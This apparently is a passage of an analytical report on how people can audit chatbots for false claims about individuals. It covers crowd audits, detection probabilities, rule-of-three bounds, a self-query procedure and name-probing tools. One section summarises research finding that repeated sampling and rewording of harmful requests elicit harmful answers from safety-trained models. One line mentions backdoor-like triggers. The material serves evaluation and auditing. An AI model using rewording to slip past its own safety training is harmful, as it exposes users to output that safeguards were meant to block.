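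The same habit has a drawback, since people look where they already expect trouble. Some participants who expected a bias found little or no evidence of it but still decided that they had been right. Participants also disagreed about what they saw. In results for "beautiful woman", one thought that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. In the workshops, people often could not tell whether an algorithm had caused the reported problem, because the report left out details such as the user's search history.

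Searching by hand is also slow, and a few examples rarely convince a developer. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to help with both problems. They tried it on Perspective API, a system that scores online comments for toxicity. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".
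2. The tool predicts how that user would rate a much larger set of comments. It can do this from so few ratings because it also has the ratings of many other people.
3. The user picks a topic, and the tool shows where Perspective API's scores differ from the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user selects examples, adds notes and produces a report for the developer.

An audit of several topics took about half an hour. The 17 non-technical participants found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits. They also raised problems that had received little attention, such as veiled hate that the system missed and slurs that it flagged even though the communities they target had reclaimed them. Participants disagreed, for example, about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to it in any context.

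Both studies examined earlier systems, an image search and a toxicity scorer, that do not write biographies, and neither study asked participants to check claims about themselves. IndieLabel's shortcut of using other people's ratings to help predict what someone finds offensive would not work for checking such claims, because those ratings cannot predict facts such as whether the person has been to prison.

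More recent projects apply community audits to current AI. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system for collecting a community's everyday exchanges with language models, along with users' accounts of whether the model succeeded. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with teachers in Hawaiʻi on auditing tools for their own community, and casts doubt on whether the usual crowds of paid workers are the most productive auditors. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that companies have also invited reports from users.

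The largest recent study tested people's judgement, not their ability to find bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 cases of bias, 500 participants and 8,010 comparisons, but GPT-5.4, not the participants, generated the cases. The model wrote scenarios about daily life, each with two reasonable options, and then played characters who differed in race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers kept the scenarios in which the groups' choices showed a statistically significant difference. If a scenario showed none, the model could try again up to three times.

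The participants saw 306 of these cases in pairs and chose which case in each pair deserved review more. When different people judged the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The combined ranking was still informative, with 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below, many more than random choices would produce. Participants gave priority to cases with high stakes and to those in which every character in a group made the same choice.

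Some participants let a disparity pass because it matched a stereotype they held. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared of anyone at the door, and another wrote that it "definitely fits". In the 451 written explanations that the researchers analysed, eight of 88 participants defended a disparity by appealing to a stereotype, and seven rejected a disparity because it contradicted one. Participants volunteered these reasons, so others may have thought the same without writing it down.

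Strangers who sort reports of false claims can often check official records to settle whether someone has a conviction, instead of relying on what sounds likely. But a reviewer with hundreds of reports has to decide which to check first, and may set aside a report of an invented crime because the crime seems to suit the person's background.

### Why an error about one person is different

Nearly all of these audits looked at errors that affected groups. When Twitter's software favoured white faces, any user with a suitable pair of photographs could see the fault, and thousands of people could compare their results. But users who ask a system only about themselves cannot find an error about someone else. Holmen's neighbours, for example, could all have asked ChatGPT about themselves without learning anything about its answer on him.

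They would also be unlikely to find a similar error of their own. If one person in 100,000 is affected, as in the earlier example, a town of 20,000 contains 0.2 affected people on average. Someone who discovers an invented conviction and asks around will almost always hear that everyone else's answers were fine. Even if two affected people meet, they may not realise that their problems are related, because one may be falsely accused of murder and the other of fraud. Sweeney could test her suspicion on other names because the fault affected them too. If the advertisement had appeared for her alone, the same test would have revealed no fault.

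In a group audit, several people can come across the same fault independently, so someone is more likely to notice it and outsiders are more likely to believe the first person who reported it. A targeted failure can be noticed only by the person concerned or by someone whose question happens to bring up that person's name.

Reproducing a reported error can help persuade others that it is real. Once a name is known, anyone can ask the same chatbot the same question in under a minute, as people did with the claims about Hanff and Starbuck. Yelp's critics could not check their claims as easily, because they had to wait and see what happened to their reviews. But if ten people reproduce an answer about Holmen, they have still seen only one error about one man, which doesn't show how many others are affected.

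Failing to reproduce a chatbot's answer is weaker evidence against a user's report than failing to reproduce a hotel rating, because a chatbot's answers vary. If each query has a 0.2 probability of eliciting the false claim and ten people each ask once, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them sees it. If the probability is 0.02, the chance is only 18%.

Asking for help is also riskier for the affected person. Madland lost nothing by posting a badly cropped photograph, but someone who asks strangers to check whether a chatbot calls them a murderer has to tell those strangers about the accusation, and some may believe it. A trusted organisation can repeat the question privately, which involves fewer people than a public appeal but avoids most of this harm.

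The names that ChatGPT refused to print are a partial exception. Users who heard about "David Mayer" found more blocked names because they could recognise the fault without knowing anything about the person. Twitter users had found more badly cropped photographs in the same way.

The affected person's own knowledge is at least as useful here as in a group audit. DeVos's participants could reasonably disagree about whether a page of pictures was biased, but Holmen knew that his children were alive. Experience is much less helpful for deciding where to look. A plus-size user has good reason to check how image search depicts bodies, but most people have no reason to suspect that a chatbot would accuse them of murder. A court reporter or a whistleblower might, because the model can mistake someone who reported a crime for the person who committed it.

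Business owners watched their Yelp pages for years because their income depended on them. Someone who has discovered that an AI makes a serious false claim about them has just as strong a motive to pursue it, and will probably keep checking after a crowd has lost interest. But most people have little reason to ask an AI about themselves before they discover such a claim.

Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single output can establish from faults that can be shown only by comparing many. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", users did not need to show how often it happened. The complaints about Apple Card and Yelp depended on a pattern across many customers, which users could not establish from outside. A false accusation of murder is like the Google Photos case, since one saved answer and evidence of the truth are enough to show that the model made the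 error.

The remedy, however, may reach only one person. When Twitter dropped its cropping algorithm, it fixed the fault for everyone, including people who had never noticed it. With a targeted failure, *case coverage* (the share of affected people whose own error is found) can stay very low even after *class detection* (learning from at least one confirmed report that a kind of error exists). A *confirmed report* is one that someone other than the reporter has checked and found to describe a real model error. If one of the 50 affected residents in the earlier example makes such a report, the developer knows that its model invents convictions, but case coverage is 2%. If the developer responds by blocking that resident's name, the model will go on making false claims about the other 49.

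## Calculating the chance that self-queries catch an error

How far class detection and case coverage can differ is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic starts with one affected person. For that person's error to become a confirmed report, the person has to ask the model about themselves, the error has to appear in an answer, the person has to report it to someone able to act, and whoever receives the report has to check it and find that the error is real. The chance that all four happen is

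$$c = a \times \left[1-(1-p)^k\right] \times r \times v$$

- $a$ is the *asking rate*, the share of people who put a self-query to the model in a given period.
- $p$ is the elicitation probability, and $k$ is the number of times the person asks.
- $r$ is the *reporting rate*, the share of people who see an error about themselves and report it to someone able to act.
- $v$ is the confirmation rate, the share of those reports that a checker confirms.

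The term in square brackets is the chance of seeing the error at least once. One answer is free of the error with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ answers are free of it with probability $(1-p)^k$.

Epidemiologists multiply probabilities in the same way for diseases of farm animals. Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, split the detection of foot-and-mouth disease in North African cattle into six steps, from the animal showing signs to the laboratory test coming back positive. Five steps had a probability of 95% or more, but the farmer calling a vet had a probability of only 70%, and the product of all six was 62.5%. These figures were the general impressions of vets at a workshop. Self-queries are likely to be much less sensitive because farmers look at their animals as part of the job, whereas people have to decide to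 ask a chatbot about themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model makes a false accusation about one person in 10,000. In a year, 5% of people ask the model about themselves, once each, and the elicitation probability is 0.2. Of the people who see a false accusation, 10% report it, and a checker confirms half of the reports. All these inputs are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. For each affected person,

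$$c = 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$$

which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

If $M$ people are affected and each independently has probability $c$ of producing a confirmed report, the probability that none does is $(1-c)^M$, so the probability of at least one confirmed report is $1-(1-c)^M$.

| | Population of 1 million | Population of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | 100 | 10,000 |
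| Affected people who ask (on average) | 5 | 500 |
| ... and see the error | 1 | 100 |
| ... and report it | 0.1 | 10 |
| ... and have the report confirmed | 0.05 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one confirmed report | about 5% | about 99% |
| Chance for each affected person | 0.05% | 0.05% |

In the larger population, the developer will almost certainly learn that its model invents accusations, but on average it will find only five of the 10,000 affected people. Having a hundred times as many users raises the chance of class detection from 5% to 99% but does not change expected case coverage, because $c$ does not depend on the number of users.

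If the error affects only one person, $M$ is 1 and the chance of a confirmed report is 0.05%, regardless of how many users the model has.

A 95% chance of class detection requires about $3/c$ affected people, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With these inputs, that is 6,000 people. In the earlier example of a country with 50 affected residents, the chance of at least one confirmed report would be about 2.5%.

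Cameron and colleagues use the same formula for the chance of detecting at least one of several affected herds. If nobody notices an infection on the first farm, it spreads to others, so $M$ grows and the outbreak soon becomes hard to miss. But a false claim that Holmen was convicted of murder does not lead to similar claims about his neighbours, so waiting doesn't make the error easier to find.

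Since the four factors multiply, doubling any of them doubles $c$, but some can increase much more than others. In the same example, confirming every report would raise $c$ to 0.1%. If everyone who saw an error reported it, $c$ would be 0.5%, and if everyone asked, it would be 1%. With all three rates at 100%, $c$ would be only 20%, because that is the elicitation probability of a single question.

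### What the formula assumes

The product for one person is exact only if each rate describes the people who reached that step. For example, the reporting rate must be the rate among affected people who saw a false accusation, not among users who noticed any mistake. Similarly, a population-wide asking rate could be too low, because people with a little press coverage may be more likely than others both to have a false claim attached to them and to look themselves up.

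Confirmation may also depend on the elicitation probability $p$. If a checker tries to reproduce the error by asking once, the chance of success is $p$. A low $p$ then reduces the chance of catching the error twice, first when the affected person asks and again when the checker does.

The term in square brackets assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to ten questions asked in one conversation are not independent, because the earlier answers are part of the model's input and it may repeat them. Each question needs a new conversation, with any memory of past conversations switched off.

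The formula for $M$ people assumes that their outcomes are independent, and this assumption can cause its largest errors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has nobody who checks such reports, and otherwise it confirms them all. The confirmation rate is still 50%, but reports are no longer confirmed independently of one another. About ten people in the population of 100 million still report an error, but the chance that at least one report is confirmed falls from 99% to 50%. Average case coverage is 0.05% in both situations, so the average alone would not show the difference.

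The share of people who have asked over several years depends on whether the same people ask each year. If a new random 5% of people asked each year, about 23% would have asked at least once after five years, but if the same people ask every year, the figure is still 5%. The asking rate should also cover only the period when the model is in use. Cameron and colleagues include a separate term for timing. In their calculation, a herd tested every four weeks has only a 25% chance of a test within a seven-day target. A developer that replaces its model every three months should use a three-month asking rate, because later questions go to a different model that may make different errors.

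### Asking more than once

At an elicitation probability of 0.2, a person who asks ten times has a $1-0.8^{10}$ chance of seeing the error, or 0.89, compared with 0.2 for a person who asks once. In the worked example, asking ten times raises $c$ from 0.05% to 0.22% and the chance of class detection in the population of one million from 5% to 20%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error, a person would need to ask 14 times at an elicitation probability of 0.2 and 149 times at 0.02.

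These figures assume that every affected person has the same elicitation probability $p$. If half of them instead have $p = 0.4$ and the other half have $p = 0$, the average is still 0.2, and a single question still catches 20% of the errors. But ten questions catch nearly all the errors in the first half and none in the second, or about 50% of all errors instead of 89%. Variation between people usually makes repetition less effective than the average $p$ suggests, and never more effective, because extra questions add little where $p$ is already high.

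The elicitation probability $p$ depends on the question, so it can be zero for one question even when another elicits the error. The embezzlement claim about Mark Walters, for example, may have had $p = 0$ for the question "Who is Mark Walters?" Similarly, a failure that somebody planted in a model could appear only after a particular phrase.

Changing the wording can recover some of the loss. Suppose that for each affected person, half of all reasonable wordings have $p = 0.4$ and half have $p = 0$. Someone who picks a wording at random each time has a 0.2 chance of catching the error with each question, so ten questions again catch 89% of the errors. Rewording doesn't help if $p$ varies between people but not between wordings.

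An average failure rate does not show how much the failure probability varies between prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave a model the same safety-related prompts 100 times each. The model failed in about 5.5% of its answers at the least random setting and 7.6% at a more random one. A rate of 5.5% could mean that every prompt fails about once in 18 attempts, or that one prompt in 18 fails every time. Asking again helps only in the first case. Broadwater found that the failure probability varied substantially between prompts.

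A smaller problem arises when a tester measures $p$ and puts the estimate into the formula. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that this gives a biased estimate of the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Suppose a tester collects 20 answers and sees the error in four. With $p = 0.2$, the formula gives a 0.89 chance of seeing the error at least once in ten answers. The unbiased method calculates the chance that ten answers picked at random from those 20 include at least one of the four, which is 0.96.

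### How small and uneven the probabilities can be

The most detailed evidence on elicitation probabilities comes from tests of harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested 313 such requests, including one for how to write an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details, on five fairly small open models with safety training. For each request, they took one answer with the model always choosing its most likely next word, then drew 10,000 more with the usual randomness.

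When giving a single answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest figure, which rose from 0.3% to 18%.

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very rare mistake by the judge would show up across 10,000 answers. But if the judge wrongly flagged answers equally often for every model, its mistakes could explain no more than Olmo's 18%, and most of the rise for Llama and Qwen would be real.

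Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully about once in eight million answers, but 28% of the time for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer. The general sensitivity to wording is well supported, but this example is extreme, and 10,000 sampled answers are too few to check an estimate of one in eight million.

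It is uncertain how much of this carries over to false claims about people. Occasionally failing to refuse a harmful request is different from guessing at a stranger's biography, and the guesses may be much more frequent. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got Kalai's birthday wrong three times out of three. The closest part of the study used just 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of an invented tree-dwelling octopus. The researchers chose questions that would produce hallucinations often enough to measure, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary questions. The study is good evidence that one answer is a poor guide to what a model might say and that a small change of wording can matter enormously, but it does not support any particular value of $p$ for self-queries, including the 0.2 in the worked example.

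Measuring a very small probability by plain repetition takes a great many answers. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the rare outcome.

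Both methods rely on the model's internal workings, so a developer can use them but a user of a commercial chatbot cannot. They also measure $p$ for a question already chosen. A developer could use them to find out how often its model generates the claim that Holmen committed murder, but would first need a reason to ask about Holmen.

### Reading a clean result

Suppose that 3,000 randomly chosen people each ask a model about themselves once and nobody sees a false accusation. If the chance of a false accusation in each answer is $q$, the chance of $n$ clean answers in a row is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

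$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-q)$ is very close to $-q$ when $q$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. For 3,000 people it gives an upper bound of 0.1%.

Drug developers use the rule to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives an example of how weak the bound can be. If 6,000 patients take a drug for six months and none has liver failure, the upper bound is one case per 1,000 patients a year. The normal rate might be one in 100,000, so the drug could multiply the risk many times without causing a single case in the trial.

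*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. For self-queries this makes a large difference. The bound of 0.1% applies to the share of *answers* that contain a false accusation, but an affected person sees one only with probability $p$. So $q$ is the prevalence multiplied by $p$, and the bound on prevalence is

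$$\text{prevalence} \le \frac{3}{np}$$

At an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.2, the upper bound is 0.5% rather than 0.1%. In a country of five million people, the clean result would be compatible with up to 25,000 false accusations instead of 5,000. If $p$ were 0.02, the bound would be 5%, or one person in 20.

Vets make the same correction to show that a region is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard formula, in which the sensitivity of the test (the chance that it detects an infected animal) takes the place of $p$. According to the review, it is convenient but usually wrong to assume that all individuals are equally likely to be infected, or that all are equally likely to be tested. Volunteers who ask a chatbot about themselves are not a random sample either. If 3,000 software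 engineers, whose names appear often online, find no errors, that is little evidence about the error rate for retired farmers.

The same calculation gives the number of people needed to find a case. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a method that never missed would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* likewise says that ruling out a side effect that rare takes 30,000 patients for 95% confidence and 50,000 for 99%. At an elicitation probability of 0.2, the number needed for a 95% chance rises from 30,000 to 150,000, even if everyone who sees an error reports it and a checker confirms every report. With the reporting and confirmation rates from the worked example, three million people would have to ask about themselves.

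#### More people or more questions

An organiser with a budget for 3,000 answers could ask 3,000 people for one each or 300 people for ten each. At $p = 0.2$, if no answer contains an error, the upper bound on prevalence is 0.5% with 3,000 people and 1.1% with 300. Asking each person ten times makes participants much more likely to catch errors about themselves, but the smaller sample gives a weaker bound on prevalence.

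Recruiting people in groups weakens the result, because members of a group tend to resemble one another. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, which is to divide the sample size by

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of people from each group and $\rho$ measures how similar they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Suppose the 3,000 people are 20 colleagues from each of 150 workplaces and $\rho$ is 0.05, at the upper end of what Stevenson calls typical for non-communicable diseases. Then $D$ is 1.95, the sample is worth about 1,540 independent people, and the upper bound on prevalence roughly doubles to 1%. The correction is only approximate when nobody has found an error, and no one has measured $\rho$ for false claims by chatbots.

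#### Silence from a reporting channel

Unlike the survey's organiser, a company that merely offers a form for reporting errors doesn't know how many people asked, so it can't treat 100 million users without a confirmed report as a clean sample of that size. If about $3/c$ people are affected, the chance of receiving no confirmed report is 5%. With the rates from the worked example, the company can therefore rule out more than about 6,000 affected people, whether it has 100 million users or a billion. This limit depends on rates that the company has probably never measured, and it would rise to about 60,000 if the reporting rate were 1% instead of 10%.

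#### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound can make a clean result look more informative than it is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how likely the result would be under two hypotheses. For a harm that appears in 1% of answers, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing the model below 5%, and many existing benchmarks are larger than that. The evidence weakens quickly for rarer harms. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so it hardly helps distinguish the two rates.

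The comparison is even less favourable for the 3,000 self-queries. At $p = 0.2$, a clean result is 97% as likely if one person in 10,000 is affected as if one in 20,000 is, so anyone unsure which was true before the survey should be almost as unsure afterwards. Kaur's calculation also shows that a procedure more likely to reveal the harm can provide evidence with far less effort than a larger sample. If all 3,000 people each asked ten times and still saw nothing, the upper bound would fall from 0.5% to 0.11%, provided that $p$ was 0.2 for everyone affected.

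The rule of three also assumes that the monitor decided in advance which error to count. Suppose a monitor tracks 20 kinds of false claim and reports an upper bound for each kind it didn't find. Some of those bounds may be too low because the monitor chose those kinds after seeing that they hadn't appeared. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem of many possible unseen events. A simple, cautious fix is to divide the 5% by 20 before calculating each bound, which raises it from $3/n$ to about $6/n$.

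#### When one person does find an error

A single error shows that the problem exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. In guidance on animal-disease surveys, *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* states that if every test is negative, one can conclude with a stated confidence that prevalence is below the survey's design threshold, but a positive test does not show that prevalence is above it. If one of the 3,000 people saw a false accusation, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence at $p = 0.2$ would run from about 1 in 24,000 to nearly 1 in 100. In a country of five million, that range corresponds to between about 200 and more than 46,000 affected people.

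## Choosing who asks and what they ask

The elicitation probability and the asking rate can vary. The question and the chatbot's settings affect whether an error appears, and how people hear about a monitoring exercise affects whether anyone with an error takes part.

### A procedure for the question

A self-query should produce an answer as close as possible to what the chatbot would tell someone else who typed in the person's name. This takes more care than most people would think to take.

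1. Start a new conversation for every question, with memory and personal instructions switched off, and log out if the service allows it. An assistant with memory can take facts from the user's earlier conversations and build an accurate biography from them. If an answer addresses the person as "you", or includes something they have told only the chatbot, memory is probably still on.
2. Ask about the full name alone, then about the name with a town, occupation or employer. A bare common name may bring up a namesake. Strangers often have the extra detail too: Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, assume that a snooping stranger starts with a full name and an affiliation. The risk is that the detail steers the model toward a stereotype, as Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*. A biography that would fit any dentist in Trondheim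 suggests that the model has only elaborated on the hint.
3. Ask open questions before specific ones. "Who is this?" reveals what the model volunteers, whereas "Has this person been convicted of a crime?" supplies the accusation. Specific questions are still worth asking, each in its own conversation, because a landlord might ask exactly that. If a crime appears only after the question mentions one, the record should make that clear.
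4. Ask about the surroundings without giving the name. The false claims about Walters and one of those about Starbuck came up in answers about a lawsuit and about company policies. A court reporter could ask who was involved in a trial they covered. If the answer never mentions anyone connected with the trial, the question was too broad.
5. Use several wordings, in each language that other people are likely to use, and repeat them. Some wordings may never elicit the error, and others may do so only occasionally. If the repeats come back word for word the same, the service may be reusing a stored answer, and they count as one.
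6. Ask with web search on and with it off. The first tests how the assistant reads pages, and the second tests what the model produces from memory. Search can easily land on the wrong person. TechRound reports that only about two in five Americans appeared on the first page of Google results when they searched for their own name. Links in an answer that should have come from memory mean that search was on, and an answer without links may mean that the assistant never searched.
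7. Save the exact question, the full answer with any links, the product, the model version, the date and time, and the settings. Save the harmless answers as well, because the elicitation probability cannot be estimated without them. The record has failed if another person cannot repeat the question from it.

Two forms of the name, three open wordings and two search settings make 12 combinations. Getting one answer from each takes no longer than asking the same question 12 times and tests far more variation. But at an elicitation probability of 0.02, the full set has only a 22% chance of revealing the error, so someone with a particular reason to worry should repeat it several times.

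Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, has published a check on himself that follows part of this procedure. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) lists results for 33 models that he asked for his biography between April 2025 and February 2026. He checked each answer against what he knew. Thirteen answers contained no false facts, and the other 20 contained between one and at least ten. Errors included the wrong year for his doctorate, jobs at universities where he had never worked, and awards he had not won.

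Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November, and GPT-5.2 made none in December. A record that listed only "ChatGPT" would hide these differences. Monperrus reports one answer per model, using the least random setting when the model allowed it, so the results don't show how often each error would recur. He is also an easier case than most people because he has published extensively and knows of nobody else with his name.

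Monperrus also tested whether a model could do the marking. Given a list of false claims he had already found, Gemini 3 Pro identified 87.5% of those in the biographies, and 99% of its matches were correct. Someone who has found a false accusation could use a model this way to count how often it recurs in hundreds of answers. The method cannot detect new false claims, so the person still has to read the answers first.

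### The answer that a stranger gets

The central weakness of self-queries is that people asking about themselves may get a different answer from the one an employer, landlord or neighbour gets, which is the one that harms them. Suppose a nurse has often talked to her AI assistant about her job and her two children. When she asks it who she is, it can use those conversations to give an accurate biography. Her landlord's assistant has no such information, so it may guess.

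Popular advice on checking what chatbots know can add to the confusion. The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) covers what ChatGPT and Gemini have inferred about their users. That is a sensible privacy check, but it examines the user's account, whereas a self-query should examine what the model tells other people. Staufer and colleagues found that some readers of their work confused the two. Deleting an assistant's memories of a user does not remove what the underlying model associates with the user's name.

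Switching memory off may not be enough, because the question itself carries information about its writer. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of signal: names and similar markers, writing style or dialect, and identities that users state outright. An assistant with memory can accumulate all three across conversations.

One study tested the effect of names in Chile. Each request for advice began with "My name is" in Spanish, followed by a name that Chileans associate with a particular gender and, in most cases, with high or low social status. The requests were otherwise identical. Averaged over nine topics, the differences between the answers were small and mostly not statistically significant. The clearest differences were in advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini's tone was more positive for high-status names by about half a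 standard deviation. Qwen-2.5, a small Chinese model, showed the opposite pattern, and a newer Qwen model showed no significant difference in tone.

This is evidence that an asker's name can change an answer, in a direction that depends on the model. But the study tested advice, not factual claims about named people. A 2025 study by Kearney and colleagues is more relevant. Abeliuk and colleagues cite it as showing that markers of dialect and social background change the facts that models state. But they also cite evidence that models struggle to infer users' backgrounds from realistic conversation histories. It is unknown how often a false accusation disappears when its subject asks. A model's memory of the user is probably a bigger concern than writing style because it can contain the correct facts.

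The best remedy is for someone else to also ask the same question, word for word, from their own account. They could also ask as a stranger would, for example by saying they are thinking of letting a flat to the person. The person concerned then reads the answers, because the helper may not recognise an error.

A small difference between the two accounts may be chance. Suppose each person asks ten times, and the false claim appears in three of the friend's answers and none of the subject's. If the account made no difference and the three bad answers fell at random among the 20, all three would land on the friend's side with probability

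$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{120}{1140} \approx 0.105$$

That is weak evidence that the chatbot treats the two askers differently, but it still uncovers a false claim, which appears in three answers that the subject would have missed.

### LMP2, a tool for checking one's own name

In 2023 Kim and colleagues introduced ProPILE, which lets people put some of their own details into a prompt and see whether a model fills in others, such as a phone number. A more recent tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), does something similar for commercial models and for users with no technical background. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes the tool and what happened when people tried it.

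LMP2 covers 50 features, from eye colour to criminal convictions. The user enters a full name, chooses three features and supplies the true value of each. The tool then goes through these steps:

1. It takes up to five sentences that express the feature in different ways, such as "Harry Potter lives in" and "Harry Potter is based in".
2. It cuts the true value down to its first two characters and adds 20 random pairs of characters. For Harry Potter's home, it might produce "lives in Ho" from Hogwarts and "lives in Po" at random. With one true value and five sentences, this makes 105 fragments.
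3. It tells the model to complete the last word and output nothing else.
4. It compares the results with those for "this person" in place of the name, which reduces the weight of answers that the model would give about anybody.
5. It ranks the completed values by how often they appear and how probable the model finds them. A confidence score between 0 and 1 is high when one value dominates.

The fragments are necessary because commercial services don't let outsiders measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence they supply. Some services don't reveal probabilities for the model's own words either, and for those LMP2 counts each completion as a vote.

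#### Famous and invented people

Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They used three small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A). Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, although the gap was narrow for Gemini and Llama. Grok-3 scored highest (0.54) and Ministral lowest (0.16) on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness that runs from 0 to 1.

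Models gave some wrong answers with high confidence. Several repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. Staufer and colleagues report that such errors were most evident for the invented people. Ministral was the exception, with almost no confidence in any particular answer about them.

A false claim that appears in every answer about a person may be a default that the model applies to many names. Someone who finds such a claim can check by asking the same question about an invented name of similar origin. If the model makes a similar claim about the invented person, such as accusing them of a similar crime, the error is probably not specific to the real person.

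#### What happened when ordinary people used it

The researchers then recruited 303 EU residents from 19 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and let them test GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The participants judged 45% of its top answers correct. For 11 of the 50 features, at least 60% of the top answers were correct, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%), native language (78%) and eye colour (74%).

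The count of 11 is less reliable than it appears. It includes awards received, which three people tested, and number of people killed, which eight people tested. Seven of those eight judged the model correct, presumably because the answer was zero. A model can also infer a lot from a name alone. Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who thought it did not.

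Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing cannot explain the results, because GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the test gives the model a hint. The random letter pairs always include a vowel, so "bl" can appear only when the user's true eye colour begins with those letters. The comparison with "this person" should remove some of this advantage, but perhaps not all. People writing their own self-queries should keep the right answer out of the question.

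For anyone planning a monitoring exercise, what participants chose to test matters more than the accuracy figures. Respondents to a separate survey of 155 EU residents worried most that a model might know or invent their phone number, home address or medical condition. Yet of the 303 people who used the tool, only four tested their phone number, nine a medical condition and three criminal convictions. Most chose harmless features such as sex, native language and eye colour.

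The two groups were different people, and testing a phone number meant typing it into the tool and sending its first two digits to the model's provider. Some participants may have been protecting their privacy rather than avoiding bad news. Either way, if people choose their own questions, the exercise will collect many answers about hair colour and few about crime. It is better to give everyone the same short list, starting with open questions that require no private information.

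Only one of the three people who tested convictions judged the top answer correct. Three people are far too few to establish an error rate, and the tool forces the model to complete a fragment even when there is nothing to report.

LMP2 measures short attributes, so it could not have produced the story about Holmen. A model could give a person's correct home town, occupation and number of children in LMP2 and still invent a murder when asked who the person is. Staufer and Morehouse say their method cannot predict how likely an association is to appear in everyday use. LMP2 sends its fragments directly to the model through a programming interface, which has fewer safety filters than the public chatbot. A data-protection lawyer they consulted suggested that users repeat the prompts in the ordinary chatbot and save a link to the result.

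### In the Weights

A simpler site, In the Weights, became popular by treating the same question as a test of fame. Former OpenAI employees Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson created it, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*. According to the site's own explanation, which appears in beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights*, it asks 13 models who a person is, without web search. Each model can give up to ten candidates, each with a short description and a confidence level. The site groups similar descriptions and calculates a "strength score" from how many models recognised the name and how strongly.

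Asking for several candidates helps people with common names, since it separates namesakes that a single biography might merge. Asking many models also helps, because checking only one chatbot tells a person little about the others. *Who's in the weights?*, an analysis of 291 people on the site, found that one model's average confidence was about 90 out of 100 and another's was about 18.

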